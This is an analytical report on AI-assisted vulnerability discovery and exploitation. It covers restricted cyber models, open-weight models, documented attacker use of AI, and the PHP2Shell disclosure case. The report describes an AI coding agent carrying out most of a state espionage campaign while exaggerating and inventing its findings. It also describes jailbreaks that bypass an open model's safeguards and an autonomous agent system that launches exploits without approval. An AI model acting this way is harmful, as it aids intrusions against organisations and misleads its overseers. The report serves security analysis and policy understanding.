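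Developers are also competing to attract defenders, which rewards finding flaws in order to fix them, so competition hasn't simply made developers less careful. OpenAI responded to Glasswing with its own restricted programme, Daybreak, which gives selected security researchers a specialised model, GPT-5.5-Cyber. Techzine describes a related project, Patch the Planet, in which OpenAI works with the security firm Trail of Bits and open-source maintainers who are struggling with a flood of mostly useless AI-generated fixes. OpenAI also limited the first release of GPT-5.6 to selected partners at the government's request. By August, with OpenVuln, three rival developers were offering to help open-source projects find their flaws.

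How long this restraint lasts probably depends on how far open models lag behind. While they are far behind, a restriction keeps a real capability away from criminals, and customers who dislike it have nowhere better to go. As the lag shrinks, customers can leave and criminals can use an open model that is nearly as good, so the restriction loses the developer more business and protects everyone else less.

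### Training on a rival's answers

The US government believes that Chinese companies are shortening the lag partly by copying. On 9 September, *US Agencies Warn China Is Systematically Extracting Frontier AI Capabilities* (Townsend, 2026) reported a warning from the NSA, CISA and the FBI about distillation, or training a model on a rival's outputs. A company might give an American model thousands of programs that contain flaws, record how it works through each one, and train its own model to respond the same way. The company never obtains the American model's parameters, but it avoids much of the work of developing good methods itself.

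It is hard to say how much distillation helped Z.ai. Mallett (2026), in *China Rivals Mythos With New Cybersecurity AI Model*, repeats reports that GLM-5.2 could be an "illegal distillation" of Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5. Opus 4.8 is unlikely to have contributed much because, according to Mosk, it was released on 28 May, only 19 days before GLM-5.2. Z.ai could have copied older models, but the reports are weak evidence that it did.

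Some hacking skills also depend less on distillation than most. A crash shows immediately that an attempt worked, so a model can improve by practising on its own. That fits Z.ai's account of how it trained GLM-5.3. Distillation would help most at the beginning, before the model has any successes of its own to learn from. If so, stopping distillation now would slow Chinese developers less than it would have a year ago.

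Distillation also gives developers a selfish reason to restrict their models. Rivals can't train on the outputs of a model they can't access, so keeping Mythos Preview private protected Anthropic's investment as well as other people's software. This benefit partly makes up for the customers lost through a restriction. It also makes a developer's motives harder to judge, since it could be keeping a model private to protect the public or to protect its product.

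### What open weights offer defenders

Project Glasswing left out Chinese software makers, independent researchers and, for weeks, European authorities. An open-weight model is available to all of them. Nobody can cut off access to it by order, as happened to Anthropic's customers in June, and a hospital or a bank can run it on its own computers without sending confidential code to a foreign company. It can also be much cheaper. In Semgrep's test, each real flaw GLM-5.3 found cost $0.15, compared with $1.04 for Opus 4.8. Guillermo Rauch, the head of the web-hosting company Vercel, expects GLM-5.3 to be "a boon for defensive security work" for this reason.

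Running one of these models privately is still either expensive or slow. GLM-5.3 has 753 billion parameters, the same size as GLM-5.2, which CAISI tested on cloud servers with high-end chips. noze mentions software that runs GLM-5.2 slowly on an ordinary machine with about 25 gigabytes of memory. A small clinic is unlikely to run the model itself and would have to pay a security company to do it.

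Chinese makers of routers and cameras should gain the most, because they had been relying on weaker models and their devices are a common target. Mosk's data on published flaws run to October 2026 and show no rise at Chinese firms comparable to the one at Glasswing firms, which isn't surprising so soon after GLM-5.3's release. If the number of published flaws at Chinese firms still hasn't risen in a year, lack of access to a good model was probably not their main problem.

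The objection is that attackers get the same benefits. SaferAI, a non-profit that tests AI risks, found that GLM-5.2 refused none of the offensive hacking tasks it was given, according to The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn't*. In CAISI's tests, the model did refuse most openly malicious requests, but it never refused to build an exploit when the request had no obvious criminal purpose. Fasano and colleagues used simple techniques to get past GLM-5.3's safeguards between 64% and 100% of the time. A skilled user can also remove the refusals altogether, and the developer cannot recall a model once people have copies.

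Running a model privately is especially useful to anyone who wants to keep a flaw secret. A spy agency that finds a zero-day with a closed commercial model may leave a record of it with the company that runs the model. It can avoid this by running downloaded weights on its own computers. The same privacy protects a hospital's confidential code, so a developer who releases weights cannot offer it to the hospital and deny it to the spy agency.

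Governments could restrict open models, and Axios reported in August that the Trump administration seemed to be considering it. Woodward and Rogoyski recommend that smaller countries keep open models as a backup, but warn that this option is more exposed to politics than people assume. A ban would probably affect law-abiding users most. Hospitals and security companies would stop using GLM-5.3, while a criminal gang with a downloaded copy could keep using it.

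## State and criminal hackers who already use AI

Most of the evidence on how AI helps attackers comes from tests. Since November 2025, AI developers and security companies have also described real hackers using it. The hackers they caught mostly used AI to speed up routine work and to exploit software flaws that already had a fix. In the clearest case of criminals using AI to find a new flaw, Google noticed before they did any known damage.

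### A Chinese campaign run largely by Claude

In mid-September 2025 Anthropic noticed that somebody was using Claude Code, its programming agent, to break into computer networks. Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025) attributes the operation to a group sponsored by the Chinese state. The group targeted about 30 organisations, including large technology companies, financial institutions, chemical manufacturers and government agencies, and got into "a handful" of them.

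People chose the targets and approved the main steps. Claude mapped the networks, looked for weak points, wrote and tested attack code, tried out stolen passwords and sorted stolen data by intelligence value. In one example, Claude spent one to four hours getting into a system, while the human operator spent two to ten minutes reading its findings and approving the attack. Anthropic, which could see the requests directly, estimates that AI did 80–90% of the hands-on work. At their peak, requests arrived several times a second, much faster than a person could type.

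If people do only 10–20% of the work on each target, the same team can in principle handle five to ten times as many targets. That was probably the group's main gain, because its methods were ordinary and it relied overwhelmingly on free security-testing tools. Claude found weaknesses in the targets' systems, but Anthropic doesn't identify any of them as a zero-day in a widely used product. The group took data from at least one technology company and seems to have passed its access to other teams for longer-term spying.

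This account warrants caution because Claude often exaggerated its results and sometimes made them up, reporting passwords that didn't work or "discoveries" that were already public. The operators had to check everything, which used up some of the time they saved. The 80–90% figure also measures only how much of the work Claude did, not how much that work mattered, and choosing the right target may matter more than hours of scanning.

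Outsiders can't easily check the account either. Anthropic published no internet addresses or malicious files from the campaign, and did not explain why it blamed the Chinese state. It also sells AI to defenders, and its report recommends that security teams start using AI. Google's security firm, Mandiant, does not consider 2025 the year when breaches directly resulted from AI. It attributes the vast majority of successful break-ins to basic human and organisational failures. Both companies can be right, since a handful of break-ins hardly affects the yearly total.

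### The criminals' zero-day of May 2026

Google Threat Intelligence Group's *GTIG AI Threat Tracker* (2026) describes the first zero-day exploit that Google believes an attacker developed with AI. Well-known criminal hackers joined forces to attack many organisations at once. Their exploit worked against a popular open-source tool for managing computers through a web page. It let an attacker who had a valid password skip the second login check, such as a code from the user's phone.

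Google alerted the tool's maker, which released a fix, and Google thinks this may have prevented the attack. According to SiliconANGLE's *Google says criminals used AI to build a working zero-day exploit* (2026), the criminals' own mistakes probably also got in the way.

Google inferred the use of AI from the exploit itself. The code had a neat textbook layout, tutorial-style comments and an invented severity score. This is good evidence that a model wrote the code, but weaker evidence that a model found the flaw, because a person could have found it and then asked a model to write the exploit. Google also points to the type of flaw. The software's programmer had written in an exception based on a mistaken assumption about what was safe to trust, a logic flaw of the kind that ordinary scanners miss. Language models are fairly good at noticing such flaws, but so are experienced people. Google's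 "high confidence" that AI helped find this one therefore seems slightly too strong.

The same report describes hackers working for states. A North Korean group, APT45, sent thousands of repetitive requests asking a model to analyse published flaws and check whether exploits for them worked. Google thinks this gave the group more working exploits than it could have managed by hand. Another group asked Google's Gemini model to help find new flaws in routers and file-transfer software. A third, which Google suspects of links to China, used AI agents to look for weaknesses at a Japanese technology company and an East Asian cybersecurity firm. Google does not connect any particular new flaw, or any damage, to these searches.

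### Attacks with nobody at the keyboard

By September 2026 attackers were letting AI agents run longer parts of an operation. *We can assume that all threat actors are using AI* (ITPro) describes attackers who broke into a cloud computing service and used agents to plan, build and run a password-stealing campaign, all in less than six hours. Google had not yet seen a fully automatic system attack real targets, but *Google says an AI framework turned security patches into exploits* (Riley, 2026) reports that Google found one over the following quarter.

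Google found a system of several cooperating AI agents, which used different models, on a server the operator had left open to the internet. The system watched for patches to popular web applications, used patch diffing to find the flaws they had fixed, then wrote exploits and launched them without waiting for approval.

The server also held data stolen from victims, and the operator seemed most interested in French media, entertainment and education websites. Notes in the system's settings were in Russian, which doesn't show whether the operator worked for a state. Markovic (2026), in *Google finds AI agent writing and launching exploits*, reports that the system was described as a "pilot" in one note. The server also held scripts for guessing passwords and removing other attackers' backdoors, so some of the stolen data may have come from older methods. Google's evidence doesn't show how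 many victims the automatic exploits compromised.

Other attackers have used free AI systems designed for security testing. On 13 November the FBI warned that hackers had been using one of them since at least August against organisations in finance, government, defence, healthcare and energy. Google saw another used in a break-in in the American aerospace industry. It also found a China-linked group building its own system, probably for espionage. These systems can find and exploit simple flaws, but they leave many traces. Google's analysts write that the systems "trade stealth for velocity", much as Lawfare's analysis of the Claude campaign had predicted.

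The best-documented damage followed the publication of two flaws in PaperCut, a program that manages office printing. Attackers had already used them as zero-days in late August. Within a day of publication, security researchers used language models to build working exploits. Four days after publication, a new campaign hit hundreds of organisations, and in one of them the attackers gained control of the whole network within minutes. GreyNoise, a company that monitors attacks across the internet, believes these attackers also used language models to build their exploits. Riley reports no evidence that AI found the flaws.

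### How fast attackers strike

For flaws with published demonstration code, CrowdStrike (2026) reports that 88% of the exploitation it observed in the first half of 2026 took place within 48 hours of the code's release. That release can come long after the flaw itself became public. The figure is widely repeated, but Coker (2026), in *Chinese Threat Actors Weaponize New Vulnerabilities in Under a Day*, presents the 48 hours as starting when the flaw became public.

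CrowdStrike also seems to count attacks rather than flaws, so a few widely exploited flaws could account for most of the total. SiliconANGLE's *CrowdStrike finds AI systems under direct attack as exploit windows shrink* (2026) reports that the company included automated attacks for the first time this year, which probably makes attackers look faster than in earlier editions of its report.

Such a count can mix different kinds of activity, as a Linux flaw from April shows. A researcher published demonstration code on 29 April, the day the flaw became public, and by the next day people were using it widely. About 94% of the activity in the first 24 hours looked like people trying out that code, and some of them may have been defenders. But CrowdStrike also saw hackers linked to Belarus use the flaw just over 20 hours after it became public.

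China-linked groups had been just as quick with React2Shell, a flaw in a popular toolkit for building websites that let anyone run their own code on a server without a password. According to CyberInsider, a researcher reported it to Meta on 29 November 2025, and patches were out by 1 December. Attacks began within hours of the flaw becoming public that month. CrowdStrike saw two China-linked groups exploit it within a day, and dealt with more than 80 victims in four days. Amazon recorded similar attempts on its decoy servers. Security Affairs' *AWS* notes that Chinese groups share large networks that hide where an attack comes from, so it is hard to be sure which group was responsible.

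The React2Shell attacks provide little evidence about AI. CrowdStrike thinks that the groups behind them watch for new disclosures and keep their tools ready, and that attackers were speeding up before the strongest models existed. AI probably played a larger part in more recent cases, such as the PaperCut campaign.

*State of Exploitation 1H 2026* (2026), by the security company VulnCheck, finds much slower exploitation. It covers 495 flaws for which the first evidence of exploitation appeared between January and June. The median time from publication of a flaw's CVE record to that evidence was 80 days, down from 120 in 2025. About 23% of the flaws had evidence of exploitation by the day of publication, compared with 29% the year before, while 30% had been public for over a year when the evidence appeared.

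The two companies measure different things:

| | Flaws included | Clock starts at | Result for early 2026 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| CrowdStrike | Those with public demonstration code | Release of that code | 88% of attacks within 48 hours |
| VulnCheck | All those first known to be exploited in the half-year, however old | Publication of the CVE record | Median of 80 days |

Suppose that software makers publish 1,000 flaws and attackers eventually use 14 of them, which is close to the overall rate VulnCheck reports. Somebody releases demonstration code for eight of the 14, and attackers use seven of those within 48 hours. A headline could give the share attacked within 48 hours as 88% of exploited flaws with public code, 50% of all exploited flaws, or 0.7% of all published flaws. The first two figures exclude flaws that nobody attacks, because those flaws have no time to exploitation.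 A company can learn from the 88% that it may have very little time once demonstration code is out, but not how likely an attack is.

VulnCheck's dates also depend on who is monitoring, because it records the earliest evidence of exploitation, and 79 organisations were the first to report such evidence for at least one flaw. A third of the flaws were in software for running websites, mostly WordPress plugins, which several of the most active reporters specialise in monitoring. The starting date can be wrong too. VulnCheck researcher Patrick Garrity said in Infosecurity Magazine's *Zero-Day Exploits Surge, Nearly 30% of Flaws Attacked Before Disclosure* (2026) that the date on a CVE record simplifies when a flaw really became public.

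### New flaws or published ones?

Google's counts are the best evidence on whether attackers are using more new flaws or more published ones. Mascellino (2026), in *AI-Found Vulnerabilities More Likely to Enable RCE, Google Says*, reports that attackers exploited an average of 10.5 flaws a month in 2025 and 18 a month from January to August 2026. New flaws (zero-days) rose from 8 a month to 11. The remainder, which were published flaws, nearly tripled from about 2.5 a month to 7 and account for about 60% of the increase.

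Much of the rise in zero-days came in August, when there were 22. Without August, the average for 2026 would be between nine and ten a month. August could be the start of a wave of zero-days that attackers found with AI, or it could be an unusual month.

Zero-days still make up more than half of Google's total, compared with VulnCheck's 23%. Greig (2026) reports in *Google* that the total covers flaws that were both disclosed and exploited during the period, which may explain the difference. It therefore seems to leave out older flaws that attackers started using this year, which make up a large part of VulnCheck's list. If so, Google's figures understate how much attackers rely on published flaws.

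Attackers can also benefit when a defender's AI finds a flaw. Early in 2026, a research agent from Hacktron AI found a serious flaw in BeyondTrust's remote-access software. One group of attackers was exploiting it within four days of publication, and five more groups were doing so within seven. They stole data and installed cryptocurrency miners on victims' machines.

Most flaws that AI finds don't lead to attacks. VulnCheck found evidence of attacks on 14 of 1,061 published flaws that researchers had discovered with AI's help, or 1.3%, about the same rate as for other flaws. But if that rate holds while the number of published flaws keeps growing, the number of exploited flaws will grow too.

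That had barely started by June. In the first half of 2026, the number of published flaws was 45% higher than in the previous six months, but newly exploited flaws rose only 10%. About 200 flaws came under attack within a month of publication, roughly the same as in comparable periods of 2024 and 2025. VulnCheck concludes that people have overhyped AI's effect so far. Another possible explanation is that attackers already had more published flaws than they had time to use. The automatic systems that Google and the FBI described in the autumn partly remove that limit, so figures from before July may not be a good guide to 2027.

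The evidence so far suggests that attackers have gained more from exploiting published flaws faster than from finding new ones. Google thinks this may be more efficient, since a patch gives a model a limited amount of code to examine. A search for new flaws may find nothing, even if it costs as little as the one that found wp2shell, whereas a patch nearly always points to a real flaw. Criminals who want many victims, and don't mind which, can attack organisations that are slow to update.

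New flaws matter more to a spy who wants to read the mail of one well-run ministry, because the ministry may install every patch within a day. Attackers can also still benefit from keeping a flaw secret. IT Brief New Zealand reports that the security company Qualys examined 52 flaws that attackers were using and found that half had been in use before they became public, one of them for 182 days.

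This changes which kind of unscrupulous behaviour benefits from AI. An attacker who waits for patches has no stockpile of secret vulnerabilities, so it loses nothing when others find the same flaws. It gains by attacking people before they update, without caring who they are. Perlroth's "death of NOBUS" could therefore happen without hindering this kind of attacker much. In the short run, faster reporting helps it by giving it more patches to work from.

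### Who doesn't get caught

All of this evidence is about attackers whom somebody noticed. Anthropic can see how people use Claude but not other companies' models. Google can see requests to Gemini and what its investigators find at victims' sites, and CrowdStrike mainly sees its customers' networks. A spy agency that runs an open-weight model on its own computers avoids monitoring by AI companies. If it also breaks in quietly enough, investigators and security firms may not detect it either.

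Some of the best evidence also exists only because hackers were careless. Google found the automatic exploit system because its operator had left a server open, and recognised the criminals' zero-day partly because nobody had removed the model's comments. A more careful team could have used the same models and left neither clue. Publicly known cases are therefore probably easier to detect and less skilled than AI-assisted hacking as a whole, and probably involve fewer new flaws.

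The same problem affects which countries appear in the reports. Gizmodo's *Silicon Valley's AI Agent Push Has Been Paying Off for Cybercriminals* notes that many of the attackers Google describes have direct ties to rivals of the United States. This is partly because American companies do most of this reporting and mainly protect American and allied customers, so they see those customers' attackers. An American AI firm that noticed its own government's hackers using its model would also have strong legal and commercial reasons to say nothing.

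The NSA has reportedly used Mythos, but no public report describes a Western agency breaking into a network with AI's help. The lack of reports is weak evidence that none has. The NSA used EternalBlue for more than five years before the public learned of it, and the public learned of it only because somebody stole it. If a Western or Chinese agency found a comparable flaw with a model in 2026 and used it carefully, the first public evidence might not appear until the 2030s. The finding that published flaws matter more is therefore fairly secure for criminals and less careful state groups, but it could easily be wrong for the most capable intelligence services.

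## PHP2Shell: one pair of flaws from discovery to attack

PHP is the programming language behind about 70% of websites, including every site that runs WordPress. On 21 October 2026 its developers released emergency fixes for two flaws, together called PHP2Shell, that could let a stranger run code on a web server without a password. Several of the organisations involved published dated accounts, so outsiders can trace the flaws from discovery to the first break-ins.

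### An old bug that nobody could exploit

Both flaws come from the way PHP handles a request that fails badly, for example because it runs out of memory. PHP could leave half-finished data behind and later treat it as valid. *php2shell*, by Calif, the security firm that first reported the problem, traces the problem's history to 2004, when the PHP researcher Stefan Esser found a related flaw and decided his exploit was too dangerous to publish. Two companies that sold exploits then wrote their own and kept them private. In 2020 somebody reported a seemingly harmless memory bug, and the PHP project did not treat it as serious.

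In 2024 a developer working for the PHP Foundation, a non-profit that funds work on the language, noticed the first signs of the larger problem while fixing something else. According to the Foundation's *Today's PHP Security Release, and How We're Strengthening PHP Security* (2026), no fix followed because nobody could show how to attack a server with the flaw, and each proposed repair had a serious drawback, such as breaking existing programs or forcing changes on the makers of many add-ons. The security team decided by consensus and couldn't agree, so work stalled and restarted for months. The Foundation calls the delay "a structural failure".

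For about two years, the developers knew of a mistake in the core of PHP but didn't fix it. Anyone who worked out how to exploit it in that time could have attacked a large part of the web. The developers weren't stockpiling the flaw, since they had no plan to use it.

### Three reports in a fortnight

Calif began an audit of PHP on 30 July 2026 as part of Patch the Planet, OpenAI's project for helping open-source maintainers. According to OpenAI's *Patch the Planet*, Calif used GPT-5.6 Sol, from the same model family that had found wp2shell in WordPress. Calif didn't expect to find anything critical, because so many others had already searched PHP with AI. The Foundation had arranged a scan with Claude Mythos earlier in the year, but it evidently didn't reveal how serious the problem was. Calif found the first flaw on 1 August after asking questions based on Esser's findings, so a person's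 knowledge of a 22-year-old bug contributed to the discovery.

Calif reported the flaw on 11 August, and OpenAI reported the same underlying mistake that day. Calif kept looking for better variants and reportedly found the second flaw on 21 August. Wiz, a cloud-security company, sent its report on 24 August, having reportedly made its first find on 19 August. The Foundation's account confirms all three report dates, and Calif's page confirms the find on 1 August. The finds on 19 and 21 August are less well documented.

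On those dates, Calif's and Wiz's finds were 18 days apart. That is very fast compared with the rates that researchers measured in 2017, but it is a single case, and people noticed it because it was a rediscovery. If researchers found 1,000 flaws on 1 January and others found 5% of them again at a steady pace over the year, two or three would turn up again within 18 days, even though rediscovery was rare. To estimate a rate, one would also need to know how many flaws Calif, OpenAI and Wiz found that summer that nobody else has found since.

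Wiz's find is better evidence than OpenAI's report, even though OpenAI's came on the same day as Calif's. The Foundation calls OpenAI's report independent, but Calif was using OpenAI's model in OpenAI's project, so the two searches probably had a lot in common. It is also slightly unclear what counts as the same flaw, because the Foundation describes Wiz's report as further ways to exploit the problem it already knew about, while OpenAI credits Wiz with independently discovering both vulnerabilities.

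The timing suggests that discoveries cluster. The mistake had been in PHP for more than a decade, and people had noticed parts of it twice without seeing how to use it. Then three organisations reported it within 13 days. *PHP2Shell*, Wiz's account (Tzadik, Tamari and colleagues, 2026), offers a plausible reason. Building a working exploit took a long chain of steps, close to the limit of what human researchers could manage, but AI models let Wiz build and adapt exploits for several kinds of website in hours. Once models could do this, anyone with a good one had a chance of reaching the same result at about the same time.

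This makes an average a poor guide to whether to keep a flaw secret. A secret could look safe for 15 years and then lose most of its value in the month after a new model comes out.

### What two months of secrecy bought

The fix came out 71 days after Calif's report. From 11 August it was the top priority for everyone at the PHP Foundation who worked on security, and they eventually worked through weekends and around the clock. In July the Foundation had hired one person to help with security reports, and in September it hired another to strengthen the code. It says it could not have put several people on the problem full time without its funding. Between 1 July and mid-October, by the Foundation's count, the security team also published 15 CVEs and dealt with over 100 other reports that were wrong, repeated an earlier report or described something the team couldn't reproduce.

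Meanwhile, other companies prepared protections in secret, which worked very well for people with small websites on large hosting services. Tzadik and colleagues thank Amazon's cloud business, Microsoft, Google, Cloudflare and five other companies for preparing guidance and defences for customers who couldn't update immediately. On release day, Stewart (2026) told customers of the hosting service WordPress.com, in *Your WordPress.com Site Is Protected Against PHP2Shell Vulnerabilities*, that they didn't need to do anything.

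A strict 30-day deadline, like the one Anthropic will use for serious flaws from January, would have expired on 10 September, and the details would have become public 41 days before there was a fix. That seems a good reason to allow exceptions for flaws that are unusually hard to fix. But the same team had neglected the problem when it had no deadline and no proof of an attack, so a deadline with exceptions still looks better than none.

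The protection also went first to customers of companies the finders had chosen to tell. Tzadik and colleagues name nine companies, none of them Chinese, though they also mention "many others". If the finders did leave out Chinese cloud companies, China's two-day reporting rule would have been a good reason. But doing so would also have left those companies' customers less prepared on release day.

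A secret gets harder to keep as more organisations share it. If each has an independent 3% chance of leaking it, the chance of at least one leak is about 46% with 20 organisations and about 70% with 40. The 3% figure is invented, but the calculation shows why a plan that needs many partners to protect the public can also be likely to fail because of them.

### The leak

The finders and PHP's developers had planned to disclose the flaws on 22 October, according to The Hacker News. At about 15:00 UTC on 20 October, the flaws' two CVE numbers began to circulate online. The numbers alone wouldn't have helped an attacker much, but more useful information soon followed. *PHP says AI review of critical bugs first sparked alarm in August* (Greig, 2026) reports that, according to the Foundation, Calif had mistakenly published a video of its attack working against several targets. Calif deleted the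 video, but copies spread, and the Foundation believes they sped up other people's attempts to build an exploit.

Someone reportedly used AI to rebuild an attack from what had leaked. The Foundation saw several supposed exploits circulate that evening but didn't identify any that worked. It brought the release forward by a day, but couldn't publish immediately because the fix was still being packaged for distribution.

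Early on 21 October, Chainguard, a company that supplies ready-built software, gave its users the fix before the official release. Like other distributors, it had received the patch in advance on the understanding that it would wait. Attackers could then study the repaired program while everyone else waited for it. Chainguard didn't respond to Greig's request for comment. It may have reasoned that the secret was already out and its own users needed protection, which is understandable. But it made everyone else less safe for a few hours, and suppliers that kept their promise had no fix to offer their customers during those hours.

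The official fixes came out at about 14:00 UTC, 23 hours after the CVE numbers began to circulate. Companies and governments took hundreds of websites offline that day. InfoQ's *PHP Patches Two Critical RCE Flaws That Were Already Under Attack* (2026) describes operators trying to work out whether they used PHP, where to get the update, and how to tell whether they had applied it.

*How the security community found the PHP flaws* (Krazit, 2026) describes the case as in some ways a model of how researchers and AI companies can work together, until the process broke down at the end. That seems fair, but the secret may have got out before the leak. *PHP2Shell* (Tsai, 2026) quotes Amazon's finding that somebody tried the attack on 17 October against one of its honeypots, decoy servers meant to attract attackers. The attempt came three days before the CVE numbers circulated, through a service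 that hides the sender's location.

Amazon doesn't know how this person got the information. One of the organisations preparing defences could have leaked it, or someone could have stolen it. The attacker could also have found the flaw independently, 77 days after Calif did. A leak would be a reason to tell fewer people, while an independent discovery would be a reason to release the fix sooner.

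OpenAI has since published a five-stage plan, based on its experience with PHP, for handling flaws that AI finds. Zorz (2026) reports in *AI-found bugs are expected to rise* that the plan lets a project's maintainers decide who learns of a flaw first. This makes it clearer who is responsible for that decision, but the maintainers would still have to weigh preparing more defenders against risking a leak.

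### Many attempts, few known break-ins

Amazon saw the first of several demonstration exploits at about 02:00 UTC on 21 October, 12 hours before the official fix. More attempts on its decoys followed over the next six hours, apparently from several attackers. Amazon couldn't tell whether any of these attempts would have worked on a real system. Arghire (2026) reports in *PHP2Shell Exploitation Started Days Before Patches* that mass activity began soon after the fix came out, and attempts reportedly numbered in the millions.

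That figure sounds worse than it is, because one automated program can try thousands of servers and fail on all of them. By late October, Wiz had seen only a limited number of attempts in its own data and knew of no working public exploit, although some of its partners had privately shown it exploits that worked against various targets.

Confirmed attacks followed. A decoy run by Adel Karimi, who leads detection and response at the AI company Perplexity, recorded an attacker running code on an unpatched version of PHP. On 25 October the security company Dream found traces of what it described as an apparently Chinese campaign that used AI. The attackers had taken full control of 25 servers, including systems in a US government-affiliated environment. They had combined PHP2Shell with a second exploit that extended their access from the web program to the whole machine.

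Dream is cautious about who was responsible, and its count of 25 includes only the victims it found. Still, Whittaker (2026) judged in *PHP had a rough week for security* on 30 October that the world had largely averted mass hacks of websites, and SC Media UK reached a similar view in *PHP2Shell exploitation confirmed, but mass attacks remain elusive*.

The flaws themselves may explain this more than the two months of preparation do. Tsai also links to an explanation by the computer scientist Steve Bagley. On a quiet test server an attacker can control what happens between one request and the next, but on a busy website other visitors' requests tend to spoil the attack. The attack on WordPress in July was much easier to repeat, and mass attacks began within two days of the fix. If PHP2Shell had been as reliable, the early filters and updates would have been tested much more severely.

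### How many servers were fixed?

By 27 October, six days after the release, Bitsight, a company that scans the internet to rate organisations' security, had found fixed versions of PHP on 26.2% of the hosts it tracked in the United States and 3.8% in China. Similar figures have been attributed to Censys, another scanning company, so the source is somewhat uncertain. The main weakness of the figures, whichever company produced them, is that such scans depend on the version number a server reports, which can be misleading.

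sonic0002 (2026), in *PHP2Shell*, gives a good example. A fully patched server running Ubuntu 24.04, a popular version of Linux, still reports PHP 8.3.6, although the official release with the fix is 8.3.36. Ubuntu adds the repair to the older version, so that an update doesn't change anything else its users rely on. A scan that only compares version numbers would count this server as open.

The table shows the shares as open hosts per million. The last column shows, for illustration, what the figures would be if a fifth of the hosts that look open had a fix the scan can't detect.

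| | Share with a fixed version | Open hosts per million | Open if a fifth of those have a hidden fix |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| United States | 26.2% | 738,000 | about 590,000 |
| China | 3.8% | 962,000 | about 770,000 |

American hosts were almost seven times as likely as Chinese ones to show a fixed version. But attackers need hosts that are still open, and China had only about 30% more of those per million than the United States. Anyone who wanted to break into American servers still had many targets.

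Hidden fixes could change the comparison between the countries if they are more common in one than the other. The two would be equally well patched only if the scan missed 224,000 more fixed hosts per million in China than in the United States. That is possible but seems unlikely, so China was probably slower to patch, by an uncertain amount. The cause could be old software, fewer automatic updates or less warning before the release.

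Old software is a large part of the problem everywhere. The PHP project released fixes only for version 8.2 and later. Greig cites an analysis by VirusTotal, a service that checks files for malicious code, which found 5.1 million internet addresses running PHP. At least 758,000 of them, or 15%, reported an unsupported version. The security group Cisco Talos estimated that roughly half of all vulnerable PHP systems might never receive a patch. The two figures measure different things, and VirusTotal could count only the servers that revealed their version. Waiting a few more weeks wouldn't have protected servers running unsupported versions, because their owners first have to move to a newer version of PHP or find someone else to repair the old one.

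Some servers that passed the October scans were still at risk. Tzadik and colleagues had warned that PHP contained other variants of the same mistake. Arghire (2026) reports in *PHP Patches Seven Critical RCE Vulnerabilities* that on 19 November the project released fixes for seven more critical flaws, one of which existed because the October repair was incomplete. Owners who had updated promptly in October had to update again four weeks later, and attackers got another set of changes to study.

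### Who won?

Constantin (2026) reports in *PHP2Shell* that OpenAI said advanced AI had found PHP2Shell before attackers did. That may well be true, but nobody can show it. The first known attempt came 11 weeks after Calif's find, and an attacker who used the flaw carefully before then might have gone unnoticed. Companies kept private exploits for the related flaw in 2004, so other people had been interested in this part of PHP for a long time.

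On the public evidence, defenders did better than they had feared. Calif, OpenAI and Wiz could all have kept an exploit that worked against an enormous number of websites, but they reported it. Doing so also brought their products and research a great deal of attention. Thousands of site owners got a fix or a filter before an attacker reached them. Attackers' known gains are small by comparison, at 25 servers, or about five for every million addresses that VirusTotal counted.

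But those attackers may have got their 25 servers with little effort. If they built their exploit from the leak or the patch, the finders had already done the hardest part for them, and they only had to care less than the finders did about who got hurt. Most hosts also still appeared to be open to attack.

Someone who found the flaw on the same day as Calif and kept it secret could have done better still, because it would have stayed usable until 21 October, 81 days later, and for longer on any server whose owner was slow to update. By the "death of NOBUS" argument, the secret should have become nearly worthless when OpenAI and Calif reported the flaw, ten days after the find. The small model earlier likewise treated a flaw as useless once defenders found it. That leaves out the time needed for repair, which for PHP2Shell was more than two months, compared with days or weeks to find the flaw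 again.

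## Agreements between states on flaws and exploits

A state that found PHP2Shell in August and kept it secret could have used it for more than two months without breaking any agreement with another state. Governments have tried to discourage this through a United Nations norm, a code for buyers of hacking tools and a British plan for a pact on AI. The norm and the code are voluntary, and the pact doesn't exist yet.

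### Why the UN norm allows stockpiling

In 2015 a UN group of government experts agreed on eleven norms for how states should behave online, one of which covers software flaws. All UN members later endorsed the group's report, according to the think tank interface, so the United States, China, Russia and North Korea have all accepted it. In July 2025 states reaffirmed the norms by consensus in the United Nations' *Final report of the open-ended working group* (2025), which describes them as voluntary and non-binding.

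Under the reporting norm in the 2021 United Nations text, states "should encourage responsible reporting of ICT vulnerabilities", meaning flaws in information and communications technology. They should also share what they know about remedies, to limit the threat. The norm mostly concerns what people outside government do. If an NSA analyst finds the missing length check in the printer program and the agency keeps the flaw secret, the United States can still say that it encourages companies and researchers to report flaws. The norm also doesn't specify who should receive a report, so China can argue that its two-day rule is a particularly strong form of encouragement.

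The explanation suggests going further, but in very soft language. States "could consider" curbing the trade in flaws and adopting impartial rules for deciding how to handle them. Under a neighbouring norm, they can consider national measures that prohibit exploiting flaws in products. A government that considers these measures but adopts none has still met its commitments.

Under another of the eleven norms, which may have more force, a state should not use its computer-emergency team for malicious international activity. China's team, CNCERT, shares information about flaws with partners that include an office of the intelligence service. If hackers then use those flaws abroad, other states could reasonably complain under this norm, though China could answer that the team itself attacked nobody.

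Some proposals are stricter. GCSC's *Norm Package Singapore*, from an international commission outside the UN, would have states create "procedurally transparent frameworks" for deciding whether and when to disclose flaws. RAND's *It's Time for the International Community to Get Serious About Vulnerability Equities* (2017), also published by the Carnegie Endowment (2017), warned that several countries were probably keeping zero-days without any process for weighing the risks. It called for an international framework, without recommending that every country copy the American process. Both proposals would still let a state keep a flaw after properly considering whether to disclose it.

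South Africa has taken a tougher line at the UN. In comments on the Cyber Policy Portal, it says that choosing not to tell a software maker about a flaw in time is itself a threat, because others may find the same flaw and use it. The UN now has a permanent forum where states could argue for a stronger norm. UNIDIR's *Global Mechanism on ICTs in the Context of International Security* records that the forum discussed the norms at its first substantive meeting in July 2026. But the main stockpilers take part in the forum, so a ban seems very unlikely.

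### The Pall Mall code for buyers

Britain and France started the Pall Mall Process in 2024 to deal with the trade in spyware, exploits and hacking services. *The Pall Mall Process Code of Practice for States* (2025), published by the UK government, is voluntary. Twenty-five states had signed it by late April 2025, including the United States, Germany, Japan and South Korea, and the total later reached 27.

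China and Russia were not on the April list. Panagiotopoulos (2026), in *Can the Pall Mall Process Curb Spyware Abuse?*, reports that Israel and India, which both host sellers, were not taking part, and quotes a researcher who found Spain's absence "striking". DeSombre Bernsen gives Russia, Israel, Spain, Singapore and the United States as examples of countries with exploit companies. Of those five, only the United States was on the list.

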